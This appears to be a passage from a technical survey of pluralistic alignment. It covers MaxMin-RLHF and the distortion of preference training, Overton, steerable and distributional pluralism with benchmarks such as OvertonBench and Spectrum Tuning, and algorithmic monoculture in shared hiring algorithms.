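Here ηᵤ is the group's share of the population, D limits the size of the features the model uses, and ε measures how unusual the group's choices are. The smaller and more unusual the group, the worse the pooled model must fit it. From this, MaxMin-RLHF derives the least the group must lose compared with having a language model trained for it alone.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. If groups want different answers, any single policy must fall short of what some group could have had. Only A gives group 1 its 0.9, and only C gives group 2 its 0.8. MaxMin-RLHF also trains a single policy, so it can't remove the loss. It changes who bears it, by choosing the policy that maximises

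minimum over groups u of E[rᵤ(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The training works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrain each model on its own annotators. Repeat until the assignments settle.
3. Score the policy's current answers with every reward model and find the group with the lowest average.
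4. Take a reinforcement learning step that raises this group's score, minus the KL penalty, and return to step 3.

Step 2 is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to find clusters. It needs several choices from each annotator, but many datasets don't record which annotator made each choice. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to tell an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Under mild conditions, two per person are enough to identify the different types of annotator.

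### A fair answer can be the only answer

In the example, the max-min rule selects B because the lower of its two group values is 0.6. Moving from A to B lowers group 1's value by 0.3, raises group 2's by 0.5, and lowers the population average from 0.66 to 0.60.

But training on the minimum doesn't make the model's answers any more varied. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of one-third, and β = 0.01. Training on the average then produces A 99.8% of the time, and training on the minimum produces B more than 99.9% of the time, so nearly everyone gets the same answer under either rule.

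*MPO* (2025) relates max-min training to a weighted sum of scores, like the earlier sums of clarity and originality but with a weight for each group. The max-min policy is the best policy under the weights that make the highest achievable total as low as possible. In this example, those weights are about 0.498 and 0.502, regardless of the groups' sizes. With the weights fixed, the policy concentrates as it does under any other weighted sum.

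The exception is when no good compromise exists. If B were worth only 0.4 to each group, the best policy without a KL penalty would produce A 43% of the time and C 57%, giving each group 0.5 on average. The output would vary only because each person would sometimes get the answer meant for the other group. Like the coin flip between an accurate answer and a readable one, this policy serves someone who asks only once poorly.

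### The 2024 experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80% of annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because neither group cared about the quality the other wanted, so a short positive review satisfied both.

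The larger test used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with different tastes. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results. For one pair, a single reward model trained on groups of equal size predicted 70% of the second group's choices. This fell to 49%, no better than guessing, when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large. The clustering step, tested on evenly split groups, put every annotator in the right group within four rounds.

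The next table gives each trained model's win rate against the original Tulu 2, according to GPT-4's simulation of that group's preferences.

| Pair and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, second group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Pair 2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
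| Pair 3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the ten-to-one baseline by 10 to 15 points for the minority group. But its reward models seem to have been trained on preferences from evenly split annotators, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and there its lead is 0.8 to 8 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. No single lead is convincing, though MaxMin-RLHF is ahead in all six comparisons.

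The first groups did at least as well under MaxMin-RLHF as in either single-reward column, so the method didn't seem to hurt them. But in the A, B and C example, protecting the minority reduces the majority's value by a third. Either these simulated groups were easier to please together, or the test was too small to detect the loss. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't measure how varied the answers were.

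There is still little evidence from real disagreements. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging serves minority groups poorly, but it uses controlled data and changes only the reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some links between social choice and language-model training as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

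### How far training falls short of the average

Minorities aside, preference training can also fail to deliver a high average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by an alignment method's distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. They assume that each person's utilities u lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to

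P(x preferred to y) = σ(s · (u(x) − u(y)))

where s sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ)

for some population. At s = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the right one 99.3% of the time. Even so, the bound is about 2.5, so the unluckiest population gets only about 40% of the average utility it could have had.

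Standard RLHF does worse than this bound. For large s, its distortion is at least about s when the policy is unconstrained, and it can grow exponentially with s when the policy must stay close to a reference model. Nash learning from human feedback matches the bound in both settings. It uses no reward model and searches for a policy whose answers do at least as well as any other policy's in head-to-head comparisons across the whole population.

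Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model produces. When the two distributions match, RLHF with clipped rewards has a distortion roughly proportional to s, within a constant factor of the best possible. They conclude that RLHF doesn't usually fail just because users differ. This is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons on their own starting model's outputs than for those who reuse somebody else's dataset.

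None of this protects group 2. The policy that maximizes average utility in the example always gives A. Nash learning without a KL constraint does the same, since 70% of people prefer A to either alternative. As Halpern and colleagues explain, an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative gets all the probability. Nash learning produces a mixture when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, if three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, it gives each answer a third of the probability.

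### Giving each group its own answer

A model that knows who is asking can avoid much of the conflict. Giving A to group 1 and C to group 2 produces values of 0.9 and 0.8, which is better for both groups than B. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy of this kind in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* and compare each group's results with the best fixed distribution of answers for that group.

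Groups overlap, which makes this difficult. A young nurse belongs to two groups, young people and nurses, but gets only one answer. Training separately for every combination of K groups could take up to 2ᴷ models. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm learns one policy from a single comparison per person, with a guarantee for every group at once. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share.

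They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of its benchmark instead of 78%.

Different groups may get different answers this way, but a member of group 1 who asks ten times still gets A every time. The developer must also list the groups before training and be able to recognise their members afterwards. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead treats the groups' preferences as competing objectives and looks for policies on their Pareto front. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to represent preferences in proportion to their share of the population rather than to protect the worst-off group.

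### When a small group decides for everyone

The max-min rule ignores group size. If group 2 shrank to 1% of the population, everyone would still get B, so 99% of people would lose 0.3 each to benefit the other 1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

One reply is that protecting the worst-off is supposed to work this way. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) defends maximin as a principle of fair distribution and separates it from the rule of assuming the worst under uncertainty, so one can accept it without being pessimistic about risk. Applying it requires knowing which group is worst off, which a training program can only estimate.

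A developer who wants group size to matter can raise each group's value to the power of its share of the population and multiply the results, instead of taking the lowest value. Multiplying the groups' values is known as Nash welfare (unrelated to Nash learning), and Halpern and colleagues discuss it as a rule that favours broad approval. In the example, B beats A under this rule once group 2 exceeds about 18% of the population. The threshold is 37.5% under the average, and under max-min B wins whatever group 2's size.

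Poor measurement is harder to deal with. Suppose ten groups are all served equally well, at 0.6, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.45, and training will then serve a group that only looks neglected. Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so MaxMin-RLHF can fail the people it was designed for when they are a small minority. When Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities in *SharedRep-RLHF*, the method needed a minority share of roughly 20% to bring the two groups close to parity.

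Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to learn which traits people value from everyone's data, and to use each group's own data only to learn how much weight it gives each trait. A small group then needs far less data of its own. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's, though the approach depends on the groups valuing some of the same traits.

Bradley–Terry scores also have no natural zero, and more data won't fix this. Adding 0.6 to all of group 2's scores doesn't change the choices predicted for that group, but A would then score 0.9 and 0.7, and the max-min rule would select A instead of B. Applying the Tchebycheff rule to groups instead of objectives removes this ambiguity, because it compares each group's score for an answer with the score of that group's best answer. The largest shortfall is 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C, so the rule selects B wherever the zero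 is set. It also stops a group that dislikes every answer from controlling the training just because its scores are always low.

The size of the shortfalls is still uncertain, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates how strongly a group prefers an answer from how consistently the group chooses it. A group that always picks B over A appears to have a strong preference, even if its members barely care which they get.

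## Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism: objectives that name a range of views

MaxMin-RLHF trains a model to give one answer that no group finds too bad, and people who read that answer may never learn that anyone disagrees. A developer can instead choose an objective that requires the model to express several views. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this.

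### Three definitions

The definitions start from a question x and its possible answers y. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for example for safety. The set of all reasonable answers is the Overton window, W(x), named after the political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

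- A model M has Overton pluralism if its output covers the whole window, M(x) = W(x). A single response can do this by bringing all the reasonable answers together.
- A model has steerable pluralism for a set of attributes A if, given a question and any attribute a from that set, its response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. An attribute can be a value, a culture or a school of thought.
- A model has distributional pluralism for a population G if it is as likely to give each answer as the people in G are.

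### A town that splits 60/30/10

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want schools to ban phones fully, 30% would allow phones during breaks, and 10% want no rule. Asked whether schools should ban phones, an Overton model presents all three positions. A steerable model argues for whichever position the user names. A distributional model states one position per answer, and over many answers it states each position as often as residents hold it.

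Of these, only the distributional model would score as varied on the measures of sameness described earlier. The Overton model could write the same three-part answer every time.

The distributional model does badly, though, on a natural test that samples an answer from the model and checks whether it matches the view of a randomly chosen resident. If a share pᵢ of residents hold view i and the model outputs it with probability qᵢ, the expected agreement is Σ pᵢqᵢ. The model that matches the town scores 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while a model whose answer is always a full ban scores 0.60.

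| Model's shares | Agreement with a random resident | Log loss | Distance from the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 60% | infinite | 0.40 |
| 97/2/1 | 59% | 1.65 | 0.37 |
| 60/30/10 | 46% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 33% | 1.10 | 0.27 |

Agreement is an average of the pᵢ, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it's highest when the model states only the most popular view. Scoring models by accuracy on survey questions therefore rewards them for dropping minority views. Log loss, the average of −log qᵢ over the residents, is instead lowest when the model's probabilities equal the town's shares.

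The last column is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It can also mislead, because a model with shares of 70/20/10 and one with shares of 60/40/0 are both 0.10 away from the town's, but the second never mentions the view that a tenth of residents hold.

The three ideals suit different uses. A researcher who wants to pilot a survey on simulated residents needs the distributional model. A parent who asks once for advice would learn more from the Overton answer, because the distributional model has a one in ten chance of giving her only the rarest view, with no hint that it is rare. The steerable model helps people who already know which view they want to explore.

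### Three kinds of benchmark

Sorensen and colleagues also define three kinds of benchmark that avoid reducing everything to one hidden score. A multi-objective benchmark reports each objective separately, and the top of its leaderboard is the Pareto front instead of a single winner. A trade-off steerable benchmark takes a set F of ways to weigh the objectives, asks the model to adapt to each, and adds up the results:

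Σ f(M_f), summed over all f in F

Here M_f is the model steered towards the trade-off f. A family of models with one for each set of weights, like MODPO's, could score well on this, but a single model with a fixed trade-off could not.

The third kind is jury-pluralistic. It estimates how much each member of a chosen jury values a response, then combines these values u₁ to uₙ with an explicit welfare function. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of such functions:

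w = ((1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, low values count for more, and at α = ∞ only the lowest value matters, as in max-min training. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the geometric mean replaces it.

Suppose ten jurors come from the made-up town. An answer that argues for a full ban is worth 1 to six of them and 0.2 to the other four, while a balanced answer is worth 0.6 to everyone. The one-sided answer has the higher average, 0.68 to 0.60, but the balanced answer has the higher geometric mean, 0.60 to 0.53. The ranking changes at α ≈ 0.54, so whoever sets α decides which answer ranks first.

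A jury benchmark makes that decision visible but still produces a single score. Sorensen and colleagues say that once a developer has chosen the jury and the welfare function, "the problem reduces to one of reward maximization". Training on that score would concentrate the model on one best answer, as max-min training does. They also concede that many philosophers think some values can't be traded off against each other, in which case neither the second nor the third kind of benchmark makes sense.

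### How alignment training changes the shares

Pretraining minimises log loss, so it pushes a model towards distributional pluralism, with internet writers as the population. Sorensen and colleagues argue that the later stages of training do not push the model this way and may undo some of the effect of pretraining.

To test the idea, they compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality test. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of the model's answers and people's answers, before and after tuning. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical.

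| Model | US opinions | Japanese opinions | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Tuning increased the distance in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the two versions they compared are a base model and a tuned version of it.

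The pretrained models also matched people poorly, and tuning made the match worse. The distance between American and Japanese respondents was only 0.26, and every pretrained model was further than that from the Americans. All these models are several generations old, and Sorensen and colleagues present the result as initial support for a hypothesis that needs larger experiments.

### OvertonBench asks people whether an answer represents them

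For Overton pluralism, the most careful measurement so far comes from Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions about politics and personal values. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity and also balanced by political party. Each person took three questions, and for each one:

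1. wrote a short answer of their own;
2. read the answers of eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how far each represented their perspective;
3. voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

A clustering algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group stood for one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The score for a question is the share of viewpoints covered, and the model's overall score is the average over all questions.

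On a question about gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. An answer that satisfied only the largest group (61% of participants) and a middle group (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants, which would raise that answer's score to 0.66.

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have averaged 0.17, so typical answers covered two or three viewpoints out of about six. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.69. That figure is probably too high, because a group rating eight models is more likely to give one of them a high average by chance.

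Chance can affect the results because the groups are small. With 1,208 people answering three questions each, every question had about 60 participants, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them was represented by about three people. Suppose a group's true average rating for an answer is 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Three raters would give an average of at least 4 about a third of the time, while 36 raters would do so only about 3% of the time. A model can therefore get credit on the benchmark for covering small groups that it doesn't satisfy.

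This might also explain an odd result in the weighted scores. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups disagree more about whether an answer represents them. But small groups may also pass the threshold more easily by chance.

The score also doesn't fall when an answer includes views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. If a town holds three views about phones, an answer that lists those three and two that nobody holds has a coverage of 3/3 but a validity of only 3/5. OvertonBench measures only coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model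 to increase its coverage of human-supported views, and this kind of training creates an obvious incentive to pad answers.

### Coverage and neutrality

Developers who write about political balance often mean neutrality. When Meta released Llama 4, it said it wanted a model that could "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and didn't favour some views over others. It reported that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Yet Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 represented more viewpoints than Llama 4 on both the political and the values questions.

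The two findings are compatible. A vague centrist answer has no strong lean, but people on every side may feel that it leaves them out. Across seven models and 15 political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and other people's judgments of neutrality. They call this a potential trade-off. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, so it is safer to conclude that a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

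The rankings also depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage on the political questions and the worst weighted coverage on the others, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions despite leading overall.

### A judge in place of participants

Because human studies are slow, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They gave it a participant's written answer and that participant's ratings of other models' responses. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Simply predicting the mean of the participant's other ratings was off by 0.70, so the language model was only slightly more accurate.

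Predicted ratings aren't yet a good substitute for asking people. The reported correlation between the rankings from human and predicted ratings is 0.88, but each comparison replaced only one model's ratings and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which guarantees that most of the ranking stays in place. Ranking all eight models by Gemini's published scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first on Gemini's scores but seventh on people's.

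### Coverage when the user has an opinion

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) takes its viewpoints from existing conversations instead of a survey. It breaks people's free-form responses into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer claims once the user had revealed a belief.

This brings two of the ideals into conflict. A steerable model might reasonably adapt to a parent who mentions that she favours a phone ban, but she hasn't asked it to leave out the other side. Neither definition specifies what a model should do with an opinion that the user mentions in passing.

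### Spectrum Tuning teaches a model to predict varied answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train models for steerable and distributional pluralism together. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, people's ratings of chatbots, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training example has a description of the task, then many outputs from the same source in random order. In the survey tasks, that source is often one person answering many questions.

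The model then trains on log loss for the outputs only. Suppose the description is "views of the town's residents on phones in schools" and the outputs are answers from different residents. Before it has seen any answers, the model does best by predicting a 60/30/10 split, which teaches it to match a population. If all the answers come from one resident, it should change its predictions as it learns what she thinks, and this teaches it to follow a particular view. Each example appears only once in training, because a model that memorised the answers would no longer predict a spread.

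In a fifth of the examples, the program leaves out the description and counts the loss only from the second output onward. The model then has to work out the task from the outputs alone.

Sorensen and colleagues first used these tasks to compare ordinary instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions. Given examples of one person's or one distribution's outputs, the tuned models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. The tuned models did slightly better on tests of general ability, so they hadn't simply become worse at learning from examples. They had lost the ability to give up their own preferred answer, as had Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models.

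Sorensen and colleagues then trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on tasks from new sources. One task was to predict an individual's answers in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | Pretrained | 42.1% | 1.50 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 |
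| | Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 1.36 |
| Qwen3, 14B | Pretrained | 41.1% | 1.74 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.6% | 4.35 |
| | Spectrum Tuning | 44.3% | 1.48 |

The three versions of Gemma have nearly the same accuracy but differ greatly in log loss. The instruction-tuned model picks the right answer almost as often as the others but is far too confident when it's wrong. The phone example showed the same contrast, with a nearly one-sided model agreeing with more residents but having a much higher log loss.

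On the multiple-choice tests, Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy improved in only 3, fell in 2 and tied in 10. On free-text tasks it mostly matched the pretrained model. The method mainly preserves an ability that ordinary tuning damages, and improves it a little. Sorensen and colleagues also report that it often covers more of the valid outputs and matches human distributions better than either the pretrained model or the ordinarily tuned one.

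The resulting model starts from the pretrained model and learns to continue lists of outputs instead of conversations, so it isn't a chat assistant. A company would have to combine this with the usual training for helpfulness and safety, and that training caused the losses.

### Setting the shares directly

Dierking and colleagues propose adding a constraint to ordinary reward training. The developer first chooses what share of the model's answers should express each view, such as 60/30/10. Training then maximises the usual objective while keeping the model's actual shares close to that target.

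If the shares have to match exactly, the best policy follows from the one for the usual objective, π*. Let v be the view that answer y expresses, q(v) the target share for that view, and π*(v) the share that π* gives it. Then

π(y) = π*(y) · q(v)/π*(v)

Suppose ordinary training would end with 97% of answers supporting a full phone ban, 2% supporting phones during breaks, and 1% opposing any rule. The new policy multiplies the probability of each answer by 0.62 if it supports a full ban, by 15 if it supports phones during breaks, and by 10 if it opposes any rule. Within each view, the answers keep the proportions that reward training gave them.

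The concentration calculated for the four time metaphors therefore still happens within each view. The model may express three positions in the right proportions but give the same argument for a given position every time.

A language model has to classify each answer by the view it expresses, and training uses these labels to shift each view's share of the answers. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the method raised the reward on one dimension of values while bringing the shares on another closer to the target. It is one of the few methods that let a developer state a range of views as a numerical goal, though the developer must also say where the numbers come from.

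### When all the candidates agree

A survey of a population can supply those numbers, but most training data consists of choices between answers that a model wrote. Those choices can reveal a disagreement only if the answers differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that existing collection methods cannot capture certain preferences for a similar reason. It introduces Community Alignment, a dataset designed to avoid the problem. According to Wu and Bodhwani, the dataset holds nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries.

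In the made-up town example, suppose a company samples pairs of answers about phones from the model whose answers split 97/2/1 among the three views. About 94% of the pairs would express the same view twice. A resident who wants no rule would usually have to choose between two arguments for a ban, and would probably pick the shorter or more polite one. Of 200,000 pairs, about 11,700 would offer two different views, and only about 80 would pair the second view with the third.

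Recruiting a more varied group of annotators doesn't help with this, since they can't choose an answer that nobody shows them. The problem also affects methods that depend on finding groups in the data. Everyone in the town would make similar choices about style, so MaxMin-RLHF might detect only one group.

The remedy is to make the candidates differ on purpose and to look for views that models rarely express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* treats the ability to represent varied preferences as an intermediate step, after which a developer can still set limits. It doesn't claim that a model should follow every preference found this way.

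### Whose views a study tries to match

Calling a model pluralistic means little without saying whose views it should represent. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and closely related topics and found that only 29 stated both a form of pluralism and a human population to compare the model with.

| Form of pluralism | General population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
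| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The entries add up to 38 because some works appear more than once. OvertonBench is one of the four works in the first row because it treats its American participants as one population. No study in the review measured whether an answer covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable.

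Another 16 works named a form of pluralism but no human population. Spectrum Tuning is one of them, because it mixes data from many sources and doesn't aim to match any one group. Tsoi and Dönmez's study of weighted objectives is another. Community Alignment instead specifies a clear set of people but no form of pluralism. The remaining works mostly used invented personas, individual users or groups inferred from the data. One person classified all the works, so some labels are open to dispute, but the overall pattern is unlikely to depend on a few of them.

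The choice of population can change the result completely. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both by 60 percentage points, but its prediction of 50% for the whole population is exactly right.

### Which views count as reasonable

Overton pluralism depends on a list of reasonable views, and people disagree about what belongs on it. In the made-up town, requiring a view to have the support of more than 10% of residents would exclude the position that phones need no rule, though a 5% threshold would keep it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using polls with a minimum level of support, or asking experts, though consulting experts is hard to scale. OvertonBench avoids the choice by counting every group that its algorithm finds.

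A narrow list gives the developer a lot of power over public debate. *POW* (2025) used everyday tasks to draw out models' political positions indirectly and found that the models rarely expressed extreme authoritarian views or ones on the liberal right. It suggests that their developers may regard such positions as unthinkable, and calls the result worrying. But a model that rarely expresses a position in these tasks may still describe it fairly when asked.

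A broad list of views risks false balance, presenting a fringe claim as one side of an even debate. Sorensen and colleagues propose that the answer also state how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that language models struggle with this. In the phone question, readers would then learn that the residents who want no rule make up only a tenth of the town.

Popular support is the wrong test for answers to factual questions. If 30% of people in a country believe that antibiotics kill viruses, a distributional model for that country would give that answer to 30% of its users, including some who are ill. Always giving the majority's answer would be right in this case, but it would be wrong every time if 55% held the mistaken belief. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that matching a population reproduces harmful answers in proportion to their popularity, and suggest first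 restricting the distribution to reasonable answers.

That solution relies on the definition of "reasonable", under which an answer qualifies if there is some evidence for it or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Read literally, the second condition allows a widespread error even when the evidence against it is conclusive. Sorensen and colleagues intend the Overton window for questions with no established correct answer, so a developer could apply it only to those. But somebody then has to decide which questions are settled, and people who hold a mistaken belief will often say the question is still open.

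Many questions involve disagreement about both facts and values. Researchers can measure whether banning phones improves exam results, but how much a school should restrict teenagers' freedom is partly a matter of values. A good answer would follow the evidence on the first point and set out the range of views on the second. None of the benchmarks described here scores the two parts separately.

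## Hiring with a shared algorithm: sameness across systems

Every objective described so far applies to one model at a time. But people use many systems, and a society can end up with very similar answers even if each of its systems gives varied ones. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers or users rely on the same or similar systems. Much of their work concerns hiring. An applicant rejected by one employer can normally try another, but this helps little if both employers use the same software.

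### A better algorithm and worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or an algorithm available to both. The firms' own mistakes are independent, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

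In a made-up case with three candidates, one is excellent and the other two are equally unsuitable. The algorithm is better than either firm at placing the excellent one:

| Ranking | Puts her first | Puts her second | Puts her last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own judgement | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Algorithm | 70% | 15% | 15% |

If both firms use their own judgement, the first to hire picks her 60% of the time. When it hires someone else, the second firm has a 70% chance of picking her, because it ranks her first 60% of the time and second behind the person already hired another 10% (half of 20%). One of the two firms therefore hires her 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, so one of them hires her unless the algorithm ranks her last, which works out to 85% of the time.

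| Choices | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 doesn't | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Switching to it raises a firm's chance from 44% to 50.5% if the other firm uses its own judgement, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if the other uses the algorithm. So both switch, and each ends up at 42.5%, below the 44% it started with. When both use the same ranking, the second firm can't correct the first firm's mistake, as it could have with an independent ranking.

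Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof compares the expected values of hires. For the first firm to hire, the expected value is U_H if it uses its own judgement and U_A if it uses the algorithm. For the second firm, the expected value has two subscripts, the first for the first firm's method and the second for its own. U_AH, for example, is the second firm's expected value when it uses its own judgement after the first firm has used the algorithm. U_AA and U_HH are its expected values when both firms use the algorithm and when both use their own judgement.

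1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms. Then U_AH is greater than U_AA, because a fresh ranking is better than the next name on the old one. A firm whose competitor uses the algorithm therefore prefers its own judgement.
2. A nearly perfect algorithm reverses this preference. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH. The left-hand side is also the total value of both hires when both firms use the algorithm.
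3. When both use their own judgement, the total is U_H + U_HH. This is larger, because U_HH is greater than U_AH: a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.
4. Make the algorithm very slightly better than at the point of indifference. Both firms now strictly prefer it, and the total is still lower than with their own judgement.

### What the result depends on

The inequalities in steps 1 and 3 can fail. Both always hold in the Mallows model, where each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor, but they never both hold in the Plackett–Luce model. That model fills the ranking one place at a time, with probabilities that depend on the remaining candidates' values. Under Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking does no harm, and firms should use the most accurate one. In one simulation with 15 candidates, a firm even did better by sharing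 its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

The most doubtful assumption is that the firms' rankings are independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that human recruiters share biases too, such as favouring attractive candidates and underrating those with a non-native accent. If the two firms' own rankings in the example were always identical, the firms would hire the excellent candidate 80% of the time, less often than with the algorithm. The algorithm does better once the firms' rankings match in more than three out of eight cases.

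The shared algorithm also does better if it is much more accurate. Suppose it ranks her first 85% of the time and last only 5% of the time. Two firms using it then hire her 95% of the time.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. In one, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. According to Hedden and Raghavan, later work shows that firms free to choose among rankings lose at most half of the best achievable total, and usually much less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. But a limit expressed as a share of the best total is meaningful only if totals can't be negative, and Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases where bad hires turn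 a positive total into a negative one.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that market forces limit the damage because a firm can profit by finding candidates its competitors overlook. That is only partly true in the example. In the best arrangement, at 91%, one firm uses its own judgement, but that firm would hire her 40.5% of the time instead of 42.5%, so neither firm has a reason to volunteer.

### Rejected by everyone

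A total can also hide who loses. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed a measure of outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the systems failed people independently:

homogenisation = observed share failed by all/(f₁ · f₂ · … · fₖ)

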